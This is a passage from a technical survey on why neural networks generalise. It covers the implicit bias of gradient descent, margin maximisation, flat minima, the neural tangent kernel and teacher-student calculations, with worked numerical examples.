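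Other results leave it unclear how width and depth affect random networks. Alexander and others prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that for matrix factorisation, a much simpler model, guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. In Pakman and colleagues' networks, the typical fitting network usually generalised slightly better when it was wider. But on MNIST with 600 images, doubling the units in the fully-connected hidden layer reduced its error only from 25.0% to 22.9%, still twice the error of gradient descent.

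Peleg and Hein observed one difference between the two methods as width increased. The estimated distance from the training images to the decision boundary grew strongly with gradient descent but only slightly with guess and check.

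## What gradient descent selects

Peleg and Hein's last result suggests that gradient descent tends to find networks whose decision boundary lies far from the training images. An implicit bias is a training method's tendency to find some networks that fit the training data rather than others, even though the loss does not require it.

In least squares with more features than examples, gradient descent that starts at zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit all the labels. This follows because every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can only reach such sums, and only the smallest-norm solution is one. With cross-entropy, the weights of a classifier that fits its training set keep growing without limit, so any similar result has to be about their direction.

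### The linear classifier

Take a linear classifier w·x, labels of +1 or −1, and training examples that some w classifies correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with logistic loss and a small enough step size then follows

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps, ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and ŵ is the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The direction of w therefore tends to that of ŵ, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is the maximum-margin solution, and the starting weights have no effect on it.

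The reason is that, for large margins, an example's contribution to the loss gradient is proportional to exp(−margin). An example with margin 5 then contributes 148 times as much as one with margin 10. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. In the long run, only the examples nearest the boundary determine the direction of the weights, and ŵ is characterised as a positive combination of those examples alone.

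Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only like 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of 1,000 and the distance by a factor of 2. The classifier can therefore keep improving long after it has fitted every training example. Its loss on held-out examples may rise meanwhile, because larger weights increase the loss on each example it still misclassifies.

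*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines this theorem with margin bounds to explain why the linear classifier generalises. The explanation depends on the data, because a linear classifier with more inputs than examples can usually fit random labels too. Gradient descent then finds the largest margin available for those labels, which is too small for a useful guarantee. The bias also depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias.

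### Margins in ReLU networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, carried part of this over to ReLU perceptrons without biases. In such a network with L layers, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by 2ᴸ. Lyu and Li therefore divide the smallest margin by ‖θ‖ᴸ, where θ is the list of all weights. For gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they proved two things. Once the loss is low enough to ensure that every training example is right, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. And the direction of θ tends to a stationary point of the problem

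minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

Kornowski and colleagues' proofs about wrong labels start from this result. With one hidden layer, the lowest value of ½‖θ‖² for a given function is its variation norm, because ½(v² + ‖w‖²) is never less than |v|·‖w‖ and rescaling the unit can make the two equal. A network that reached the true minimum would therefore compute the function with the smallest variation norm among those that fit the data, even if it was trained without weight decay.

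Apart from the question of the true minimum, the theorem has several gaps. It does not cover networks with biases, although Lyu and Li saw the normalised margin rise in those too. Their version for steps of ordinary size requires a smoothness that ReLUs lack. The theorem also assumes that training reaches a low loss. Ordinary training stops far from the limit, after a few dozen passes through the data. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes and still rising slowly. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, at a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

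### A stationary point with needlessly large weights

At a stationary point, no small change reduces the weights to first order, but a nearby point may still be better. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1, and a network with two hidden units and no biases. Suppose that initially the first unit is on for both inputs and has a positive outgoing weight, while the second unit is off for both.

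The second unit then has a gradient of zero and never changes. The first has to fit both inputs, which point in nearly opposite directions, so it ends up pointing straight up between them. After scaling to margin 1, its incoming weights are (0, 2) and its outgoing weight is 2, so the sum of squares is 8. With one unit for each input, the sum would be only 3.9. The stationary point is not a local optimum, because tilting the first unit slightly towards one input and using the second to make up the shortfall on the other would already reduce the sum.

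Vardi and colleagues stress that random weights produce such a start with a fixed positive probability. That probability is small. If all directions are equally likely, each unit has about an 8% chance of being on for both inputs and the same chance of being off for both, so the bad start occurs about 0.6% of the time, counting both ways of assigning the roles. Moving the inputs closer to exact opposites can make the wasted weight arbitrarily large, but it also makes the bad start rarer. In a wide network, some unit would almost certainly be on for just one of the inputs.

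The example does refute the general claim that gradient descent maximises the margin of ReLU networks. Vardi and colleagues construct another counterexample, in which every hidden unit ends with non-zero weights. They also prove that with one hidden layer, if no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example, the stationary point is a local optimum, though not necessarily the global one. For fully-connected networks without ReLUs, the optimum is always global.

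### One ReLU unit and the squared loss

In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) prove that for squared loss no function of the weights describes the bias exactly, even for a single unit max(0, w·x) trained by gradient flow from zero weights.

Their example has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with target outputs 16, 18 and 0. The number γ can be zero or positive. Whatever its value, the weights (5, −1, s) fit all three targets for every s ≤ 0, and s = 0 gives the shortest list of weights. Gradient flow arrives at a different s for each γ:

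| γ | Final value of s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

At first, the second weight rises above zero, so for positive γ the unit is on for the third input and its output is too high. Training corrects this by lowering the third weight. Later the second weight falls, the unit switches off for the third input, and the third weight stops changing. The result depends on the path training takes, because the path determines how long the unit is on.

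Suppose gradient flow always ended at the weights that minimise some function R(w) among those that fit the data. All the end points in the table fit the data for every γ, so R must have the same value at each of them. Rotating the inputs rotates the path, and multiplying the targets by a constant stretches it, which gives many more pairs of points with equal R. Vardi and Shamir link these pairs together to show that R must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

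This excludes an exact rule that depends only on the weights, but a good approximate rule exists here. The distance between the unit's weights and any fitting weights never increases during training, so the weights end at most twice as far from their start as the nearest fit. In the example, they are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest weights that fit. If a ReLU unit with small weights fits the data, the factor-of-two bound is enough for a standard generalisation guarantee. Rules that also depend on the data remain possible, but they need more content than "whatever gradient flow returns".

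Vardi and Shamir extend the argument to a hidden unit with incoming weights w and a trainable outgoing weight v. Gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so if both layers start near zero, they end up about equally large. Under an assumption based on simulations, they show that R can capture only this balance. The balance alone does not limit the test error.

### Flat minima and the step size

Real training takes steps of finite size, which creates a bias that gradient flow lacks. Near a minimum at w = 0 in one dimension, the loss is approximately ½λw², where λ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so w jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, and w gets further away with each jump. Gradient descent settles only if λ is less than 2/η, which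 is 20 here.

With many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian, whose largest eigenvalue is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) restate the rule that a minimum is stable under the linearised steps near it exactly when this eigenvalue is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This limit matters even if training never settles, because Cohen and others found in experiments that the largest eigenvalue typically rises during training until it is close to 2/η and then hovers there, a state known as the edge of stability.

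A minimum is flat if its curvature is low, as measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or by its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. The idea that flat minima generalise better dates from the 1990s. If it is right, large steps help generalisation by excluding sharp minima.

Dinh and others objected in 2017 that flatness is not a property of the function a network computes. For half the squared error, the trace of the Hessian at a network that fits the training data exactly is the average squared length of the gradient of its output with respect to its weights. Consider a unit with w·x = 1 and outgoing weight 1, on an input x of length 1. It contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to the squared length on that input. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but raises this contribution to 100 + 0.01. Rescaling can therefore make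 any good network sharp and many bad ones flatter.

Rescaling cannot make a network arbitrarily flat, since c² + 1/c² is never below 2. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) therefore compare networks only after rescaling each to be as flat as possible. For one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases and d normally distributed inputs, they find that the trace is then of order √d·(|v₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |v_m|‖w_m‖), so the flat networks are those with a small path norm. According to their theorem, the flattest networks that fit the data generalise if the labels depend on a few directions of the input and contain little noise. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead responds to Dinh with a measure of sharpness that rescaling does not change, and gives a PAC-Bayes bound based on it.

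The theorem of Vardhan and colleagues seems to need an extra condition. They assume as many training examples as there are numbers in each input, which makes it possible to choose weights so that each hidden unit is on for only one example. Such a network memorises the labels, yet its trace is also of order √d, because each unit contributes to the average over the n examples through only one of them.

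Wen, Li and Ma had already shown in 2023 that networks with units of this kind can be among the flattest that fit the training data and still not generalise. Their task was XOR, where every entry of the input is +1 or −1 and the label depends on whether two of the entries agree. Each input is then a corner of a cube, and a unit with a bias can separate that corner from all the others.

### Stable minima with one input

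For networks with a single input x, the step size does prevent memorisation. Qiao and colleagues study ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width, trained with half the squared error. The function is a chain of straight pieces, and they measure its roughness by adding up the sizes of its changes in slope, each multiplied by a factor g(x) that depends on where the change occurs. If the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, every network whose curvature is at most 2/η satisfies

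weighted sum of slope changes ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + √(2 · training loss).

The factor g(x) is roughly the squared share of training inputs on one side of x, multiplied by their average distance from x, for whichever side gives the smaller product. A change in slope in the middle of the data affects many examples, so it adds a lot of curvature to the loss. For evenly spread inputs, g is 0.14 at x = 0 but only 0.00017 at x = 0.9. With η = 0.1 and no training loss, the slope can change by at most about 68 in total near the centre, but by up to about 55,000 near 0.9.

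If the true function is zero and the labels at n evenly spaced points contain noise of standard deviation σ, a function that fits every label must change its slope by about σn at each point, or about σn² in total. Gradient descent cannot settle on a function that bends this much unless the learning rate is below about 1/(σn²). With a fixed learning rate and enough data, it therefore cannot fit all the noise.

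Away from the edges of the data, the generalisation gap of stable solutions shrinks like n^(−2/5), where n is the number of training examples. If the training loss is also no higher than that of the true function, the squared distance from the true function shrinks like n^(−4/5), which is the best possible rate for functions with a limited total change in slope. Methods that predict with a fixed weighted sum of the labels can't do better than n^(−3/4) in the worst case. With 100 times as much data, an error that shrinks like n^(−4/5) falls by a factor of about 40, while one that shrinks like n^(−3/4) falls by a factor of about 32.

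This is one of the few theorems that include the learning rate, the data and the size of the error together without adding a penalty to the loss. However, Qiao and colleagues do not prove that training reaches a low enough loss. The result also depends on squared loss. With cross-entropy, the curvature shrinks as the scores grow, so the 2/η limit on curvature eventually rules out far fewer solutions.

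### More inputs

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to d-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a ball. The weak control near the edges becomes the main problem, because most of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In ten dimensions, 65% of the volume is within a tenth of the radius of the surface. A hidden unit that is on only in a small cap there is on for very few examples, so it can have large weights without adding much curvature. The number of separate caps grows exponentially with the dimension.

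The largest generalisation gap among stable solutions still goes to zero as n grows, but for the worst source of data it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving the gap then takes at least 45 times as many examples for d = 10, and 10¹¹⁸ times as many for d = 784. For networks that minimise a loss with weight decay, the guaranteed upper bound on the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as many examples are enough to halve it. So small weights and low curvature are very different restrictions in high dimensions.

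The lower bound concerns the worst stable network, which gradient descent might avoid, but it did not in an experiment by Liang and colleagues. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a learning rate η of 0.9, the curvature stayed near 2/η ≈ 2.2, but the units kept large weights and each was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, which indicates that the network had fitted the noise. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the error was 0.055. Because the two runs differ in both settings, they do not isolate the effect of the learning rate, but they show that low curvature was not enough to prevent the network from fitting the noise.

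### The shape of the data

Images do not fill a ball evenly. In a follow-up, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) argue that generalisation depends on how easily hidden units can cut the data into small separate groups. If the examples lie on a limited number of flat m-dimensional pieces, a unit can distinguish examples on the same piece only through the part of its weights that points along that piece. The bound on the generalisation gap then shrinks like n^(−1/(2m+4)), however many input dimensions the network has.

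Data on a sphere are the opposite extreme, because a hidden unit can be active on any single point and zero on all the others. For any n examples with labels between −D and D, some network with at most n hidden units fits every label with a curvature of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. With labels of ±1 and 60,000 examples, this bound is barely above 1, so the network is stable at any learning rate up to almost 2. Many norm-based bounds assume that every image is scaled to length 1, which puts the data on a sphere. Low curvature alone therefore cannot guarantee generalisation on these images.

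The experiments follow the same pattern. In 50 dimensions with noise of variance 1, the trained network's mean squared error against the true function at the training inputs was 1.02 for data on a sphere and 0.07 for data on 20 lines. The follow-up also compared 30,000 MNIST images with the same number of random Gaussian inputs, labelled by the same function. Gradient descent soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but had still not fitted it on the images after tens of thousands of steps. Zhang and colleagues had likewise found random pixels easier to fit than photographs.

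This makes the geometry of images a plausible part of the explanation, but the bound is far from a prediction. Even if MNIST lay on flat pieces of only ten dimensions, halving the bound would take about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many images. The theorems also apply only to networks with one hidden layer, and nobody has worked out how the limit on curvature restricts the separate layers of a deeper network.

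### Changing one training example

Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. It measures how much the trained network's loss can change when one training example is replaced, and is different from the stability of a minimum. If the loss on any example never changes by more than β, the expected generalisation gap is at most β, because the replaced example is a test example for the network trained without it.

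We can estimate β for stochastic gradient descent by comparing two runs that make the same random choices but whose training sets differ in one of n examples. With one example per step, the runs use different examples only when the one that differs comes up, on average once in n steps. In all other steps, the change in the distance between the runs depends on the factor 1 − ηλ from above. If the loss is convex, λ is never negative, so the distance does not grow in those steps when the learning rate is small enough. After T steps, the distance is then at most of order ηT/n, which is small if T is not much larger than n.

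The loss of a ReLU network is not convex, so λ can be negative. With λ = −1 and η = 0.01, the distance grows by 1% per step, or by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. The curvature may not be this negative at every step of a real run, but a worst-case guarantee has to allow for it, so the guarantee weakens rapidly with longer training unless the learning rate shrinks. Soudry and colleagues therefore credit this approach with explaining early stopping and single passes through the data, whereas deep networks often benefit from training to convergence.

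Random labels are also a problem here, as they are for capacity bounds, because a β that holds for every possible training set must hold for randomly labelled ones. Measuring stability on the actual data distribution avoids this problem, but small differences still grow over many steps.

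## Cases where test error can be calculated

Guarantees for gradient descent are loose partly because nobody has a general way to track how the hidden units change during training. In some simplified settings, theorists can calculate the expected test error itself. One is the kernel regime, where the hidden units barely change and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

### Linearising the network

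Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w, and w₀ for its random starting weights. As long as w stays close to w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at x. It does not change during training, so the right-hand side is a linear model with one fixed feature per weight. Gradient descent on half the squared error then depends on the inputs only through the neural tangent kernel,

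K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀).

A step on the training example (x′, y) with learning rate η changes the output at x by η·K(x, x′)·(y − f(x′)). So the kernel K measures how much correcting the output for one input changes the output for another.

For one hidden layer, the kernel has a simple form. Take m ReLU units without biases, fixed outgoing weights of √(2/m) or −√(2/m), and inputs of length 1. A unit contributes (2/m)·(x·x′) if it is on for both inputs, and nothing otherwise. If the angle between the inputs is θ, a share (π − θ)/2π of randomly drawn units is on for both, so in a very wide network

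K(x, x′) = cos θ · (π − θ)/π.

This is 1 for identical inputs, 1/3 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. The individual starting weights have averaged out.

Width also keeps the weights close to their initial values. If each unit's incoming weights move by about 1/√m, each unit changes the output by about 1/m, because its outgoing weight is also of order 1/√m. The changes from all m units can add up to a change of order 1, even though no unit's incoming weights have changed direction noticeably. This fits the finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that the trained incoming weights in wide networks are almost parallel to the initial ones.

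### A formula for the test error

If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, gradient descent in the kernel regime ends at the exact fit that needs the smallest change in the weights. Kernel ridge regression generalises this by adding a penalty of strength δ, and stopping training early has a similar effect. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) simplifies a formula that Sollich derived in 2001 for the expected test error of kernel ridge regression.

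The formula breaks the kernel up into functions φ₁, φ₂, … that have mean square 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over the source of data:

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

The φᵢ are the kernel's eigenfunctions and the λᵢ its eigenvalues. The true function is a sum v₁φ₁ + v₂φ₂ + …, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². With n training examples, one first finds the positive number κ that solves

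n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

The learnability of φᵢ is Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), the share of that function which the fit recovers on average. The expected squared error on new noisy examples is then

n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) · ( Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ² ).

Without a penalty, the learnabilities add up to exactly n. Simon and colleagues proved this conservation law for every kernel and every complete set of orthogonal functions. A kernel that makes some functions easier to learn therefore makes others harder.

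Suppose ten eigenfunctions have eigenvalue 9 and ninety have eigenvalue 1/9, and there are 18 examples, no noise and no penalty. Then κ = 1, because this gives learnabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 10 · 0.9 + 90 · 0.1 = 18, the number of examples. The squared learnabilities add up to 10 · 0.9² + 90 · 0.1² = 9, so the factor in front is 18/(18 − 9) = 2. If the true function has mean square 1 and consists only of the first ten eigenfunctions, the error is 2 · 0.1² = 0.02. If it consists only of the other ninety, the error is 2 · 0.9² = 1.62, which is worse than predicting 0 everywhere. With 50 examples, the two errors fall to 0.0005 and 0.69.

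The formula also gives the right answer for a lookup table. If there are M equally likely inputs, a table corresponds to a kernel that is zero for any two different inputs. Its M eigenvalues are equal, every learnability is n/M, and the error for any noiseless function of mean square 1 comes out as 1 − n/M. This is correct, since the table answers 0 on all inputs it has not stored. The table and the network both fit the training data, but the network's kernel has unequal eigenvalues, and it generalises if the true function consists mainly of eigenfunctions with large ones. (With noisy labels, M equal eigenvalues multiply the noise by M/(M − n), which reproduces the double descent peak at M = n.)

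Simon and colleagues tested the formula on ReLU perceptrons with four hidden layers of 500 units. The tasks were artificial functions on a circle, a sphere and the corners of a cube, and two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The calculated errors closely matched the measured ones, in one experiment even for networks only 20 units wide. Simon and colleagues did not test large training sets. Their derivation of the formula, unlike that of the conservation law, is not rigorous, because it treats the eigenfunctions as independent, normally distributed random numbers.

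This explains well why networks in the kernel regime generalise, but calculating the error requires the coefficients vᵢ of the true function. For images, these have to be estimated from a large labelled sample, which could equally serve as a test set.

With a penalty, the expected training error is (δ/nκ)² times the expected test error, whatever the true function is. In the example above, with 20 training examples and δ = 2, κ is again 1, so the training error is 1% of the test error. Since κ depends on the inputs but not on the labels, one can estimate it from unlabelled images and then calculate the test error from the training error. Jacot and others (2020) and Wei and others (2022) had already derived estimates that need only training data. The ratio can't be used to calculate the test error of a network that interpolates, because δ and the training error are both zero.

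### Very wide deep networks

The formula describes kernel regression, so a proof about networks also has to show that gradient descent stays close to it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, did this for deep ReLU networks and squared loss. Up to logarithms, the squared distance from the true function shrinks at least as fast as

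n^(−2β/(2β + γ)).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the eigenvalues fall (λᵢ is at most of order i^(−1/γ)). β is larger when the true function is more concentrated on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. No method can achieve a better rate for all functions with the same β and γ. For β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the rate is 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

Earlier work on such regression problems required a width that grew exponentially with depth. Zhou and colleagues reduce this to a polynomial, but a very large one. For two hidden layers, 784 inputs, 60,000 examples and the same β and γ, the required width is about 10⁴⁰ units per layer, ignoring constants. Training must also stop after about √n steps, or 245 for 60,000 examples, so the theorem covers early stopping rather than interpolation. The theorem shows that a sufficiently wide network can do as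 well as its kernel, but doesn't show that it can do better.

### What fixed features miss

A kernel can need far too many examples when the label depends on only a few directions of the input. Suppose an input has 100 entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three entries. The tangent kernel of a fully-connected network depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them, so all 161,700 products have the same learnability, L. By the conservation law, L is at most n/161,700 with n training examples. The expected squared error is never below (1 − L)², so reducing it to 0.25 takes at least 80,850 examples. For a product of four entries, the minimum is nearly two million. For a product of all the entries, Simon and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the input.

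Far fewer examples are usually enough to identify the three relevant entries. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong choice of three entries still fits is about 1 in 6,600. Gradient descent does not search through all the choices, and a trained perceptron may need many more than 30 examples. But if training made its hidden units respond mainly to the three relevant entries, the network would have to distinguish only eight cases. Adapting the hidden units to the task in this way is called feature learning, and the kernel regime excludes it by definition.

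### A teacher of the same shape

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated the test error of a perceptron that does learn features. The number of hidden units, k, is proportional to the number of inputs, d, and the number of training examples is αd² for some constant α. The number of weights also grows like d², so the examples and the weights remain comparable in number. The inputs are normally distributed. The labels come from a teacher network of the same shape, with random weights and some added noise:

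f(x) = (1/√k) · v·max(0, Wx/√d),

where W contains the teacher's hidden weights and v its outgoing weights.

The student is a network of the same shape as the teacher. It learns by Bayesian averaging over all weight settings, using the correct distribution of the teacher's weights and the correct noise level. No other method has a lower expected squared error on this task, so the calculation gives a lower bound on that error for any training method.

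A ReLU can be written as the sum of a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and higher parts that are uncorrelated for normal inputs. If the outgoing weights average zero, the linear part accounts for 73% of the variance of the teacher's output, the quadratic part for 23% and the higher parts for 3%. The linear part has d unknown coefficients and the quadratic part about d²/2. The next nonzero part is fourth-order, with about d⁴/24 coefficients. With αd² examples, the student can learn the linear part completely and the quadratic part to some extent, but it cannot learn the higher coefficients one by one. It can learn the higher parts only by recovering the teacher's individual hidden units, since all the coefficients come from the same kd weights.

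With outgoing weights of average zero and mean square 1, and after subtracting the noise in the labels, the error is

0.080·(1 − R) + average of v²·(g(1) − g(Q(v))).

R measures how well the student's quadratic part matches the teacher's. Q(v) measures how closely the student's hidden units with outgoing weight v match the teacher's. Both are 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The function g adds up the higher-degree parts and rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 0.011.

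For small α, Q is zero. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are, for example, normally distributed or each +1 or −1. The student fits the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without matching any of its units. Above a critical α, individual student units begin to match individual teacher units. This change is called the specialisation transition. Units with large outgoing weights specialise first, since they affect the labels most. If all outgoing weights are equal, the units specialise together.

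### Checks against sampling and Adam

Barbier and colleagues tested the ReLU curves with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Their networks had 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. In one test with equal outgoing weights and α = 1 (40,000 examples), the sampler started at the teacher's weights but lost all agreement with the higher parts. With normally distributed outgoing weights and α = 3, it kept this agreement at the calculated level. The measured errors were also close to the calculated ones. In a similar test, a model with fixed random ReLU features had a higher error than the optimal network, despite having three times as many adjustable weights and a tuned penalty.

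Those samplers started at the solution. When the sampler started from random weights, with outgoing weights limited to four values, it quickly reached the error of the universal phase and then stopped improving for a while. It eventually moved towards the specialised solution, but the time this took grew exponentially with the number of inputs. For normally distributed outgoing weights, the experiments did not settle whether specialisation is hard to reach.

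Adam also got stuck when the outgoing weights of a ReLU teacher were equal, but at twice the universal error. This suggests that Adam produces something like a single random draw of the weights by Bayes' rule. Given the training data, such a draw has the same distribution as the teacher's weights. On average, its predictions are therefore as far from the average over all draws as the teacher's are, and the two squared deviations add up to twice the error of that average. Averaging the predictions of s independent draws reduces the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/s.

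Widening the student supports this reading. With a teacher of 100 hidden units, a student of 500 units trained with Adam reached about the error calculated for an average of five draws, which is 1.2 times the universal error. Extra width may help because a wide network contains several solutions and averages them, and few other accounts of this benefit are quantitative. However, the evidence comes from one artificial task, and none of the wide students reached the specialised error in a feasible time.

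### How far the teacher model carries over

For the MNIST training set, α would be only about 0.1. So few examples would probably leave the student in the universal phase if the images had unrelated pixels and a random teacher had labelled them. But the pixels of real images are correlated. Barbier and colleagues tried MNIST images reduced to 12 × 12 pixels and labelled by a random teacher that used tanh. A version of the theory that accounts for these correlations predicted the error well, except for small training sets. They list correlated inputs as an open problem for ReLU networks.

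The labels in that test were not digits. In all these calculations, the student has the same shape as the teacher and makes correct assumptions about it, but no such teacher is known for handwritten digits. The theory calculates the error of the best possible learner, and its link to Adam comes from experiments.

The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is often accurate but not rigorous. For ReLU networks, it includes a further step that may be only approximate. When every hidden unit squares its input, the equations can be compared with an exact result, and specialisation is impossible. Yet the equations seem to predict specialisation in these networks when there are fewer hidden units than inputs. The discrepancy is small, and Barbier and colleagues cannot rule out numerical error as the cause.

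The theory does not cover ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the activation function must have no constant or quadratic part, which allows tanh. With three or more, it must also have no linear part, which excludes ordinary tanh. These conditions limit the number of quantities to track, and Barbier and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to dropping them. For the activation functions the theory covers, the student recovers the layers nearest the input best, and deeper teachers require more examples per layer.

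### Learning a rule and its exceptions

A simpler model shows how one network can learn a rule and also memorise labels that contradict it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) labels most training inputs by a linear rule and gives the rest, a share ε, random labels. For training, this is the same as flipping a share ε/2 of the labels. The setup differs from label flipping in that the learner is tested both on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the random labels, which stand for facts that must be memorised.

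Their learners are a linear classifier and kernel regression, with the number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, d. The kernels correspond to infinitely many random hidden units of which only the outgoing weights train. For two inputs, let ρ be their product x·x′ divided by d. This is close to 0 for two different random inputs and close to 1 for an input with itself. As a result, only two numbers matter:

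μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

The kernel's linear part, whose strength is set by μ₁, learns the rule. The non-linear part, whose strength is set by μ⋆, has almost no effect between different inputs. It works like a private feature for each training example, which lets the learner store that example's label without changing its predictions elsewhere. On new inputs, these private features have the same effect as a penalty of relative size μ⋆²/μ₁² on the linear part.

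Farné and colleagues plot the results for 10% random labels and about 2.2 examples per input dimension. Solving their equations for squared loss, with the explicit penalty reduced to almost nothing, gives:

| Learner | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Error on random training labels | Error on the rule for new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0 | 19.6% | 22.9% |
| Kernel of the S-shaped function erf | 0.09 | 0% | 22.1% |
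| Kernel of the ReLU | 0.36 | 0% | 21.2% |

With the best explicit penalty, all three reach 20.8% error on the rule, and no method can do better than 20.1%. The penalty improves generalisation, but the learner no longer reproduces some of the random labels. The ReLU kernel can memorise all of them with an increase in error of only 0.4 points, and a kernel with a ratio of about 0.94 could do so with no increase. Random labels therefore do not harm generalisation here if the kernel has enough non-linear strength to store them separately from the rule.

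The calculation covers fixed features and a linear rule. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Farné and colleagues found that fixed kernels still had to trade learning the rule against memorising, but that the features of trained deeper networks made this trade-off much smaller. They suggest that feature learning creates a similar division between rule and memory, but leave open how training produces it.

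### Following the kernel during training

Litman and Guo follow the tangent kernel as it changes, so they need neither fixed features nor a teacher. Their basic theorem concerns gradient flow, where the kernel for the current weights determines how the outputs change at every moment. They add up the kernel's effects over the whole run. The signal channel consists of the combinations of training outputs along which training reduced the loss at some point, and the reservoir consists of those along which it never did.

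For example, suppose that the training set contains the same image twice, once with label 1 and once with label 0. The network gives both copies the same output, so training can change the average of the two outputs but not their difference. The average belongs to the signal channel and the difference to the reservoir. The disagreement between the labels remains as training error and has no effect on the output for any other image. Litman and Guo prove that, in general, error in the reservoir never affects the output on a new input, because it does not change the weights.

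They use the reservoir to explain why label noise can be harmless. But the reservoir holds only error that training has not removed, so none remains there if a network fits every wrong label exactly. Extending the reservoir to include combinations that training moved only slightly does not help either. For squared loss, their formulas imply that when the training error reaches zero, the whole initial error lies in the directions along which training reduced the loss most effectively. The influence of the wrong labels must then pass through the signal channel, and the theorem does not limit how much of it reaches new inputs.

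A separate argument applies to the signal channel. In stochastic gradient descent, a real pattern pushes the weights in the same direction in every batch, so its effect grows in proportion to the training time T. Random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only like √T. Noise shared by all batches of one training set does not cancel across batches. To show that its effect is of order T/√n, Litman and Guo assume that replacing two training examples barely changes the relevant gradients. This assumption is close to a kind of stability that nobody has proved for ordinary ReLU networks trained to interpolate.

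Their exact relation between training and test outputs for squared loss has the form

change in test outputs = A · (change in training outputs).

The matrix A comes from the kernels along the path the weights took. In the experiment, the kernel's distance from its starting value rose to 4.8 times its initial norm, so the network was far from the kernel regime. The changes in test outputs calculated with A still had a correlation of 0.991 with the measured changes and a relative error of 16.5%. The identity is exact for gradient flow, so the remaining error presumably comes from finite steps and numerical approximation.

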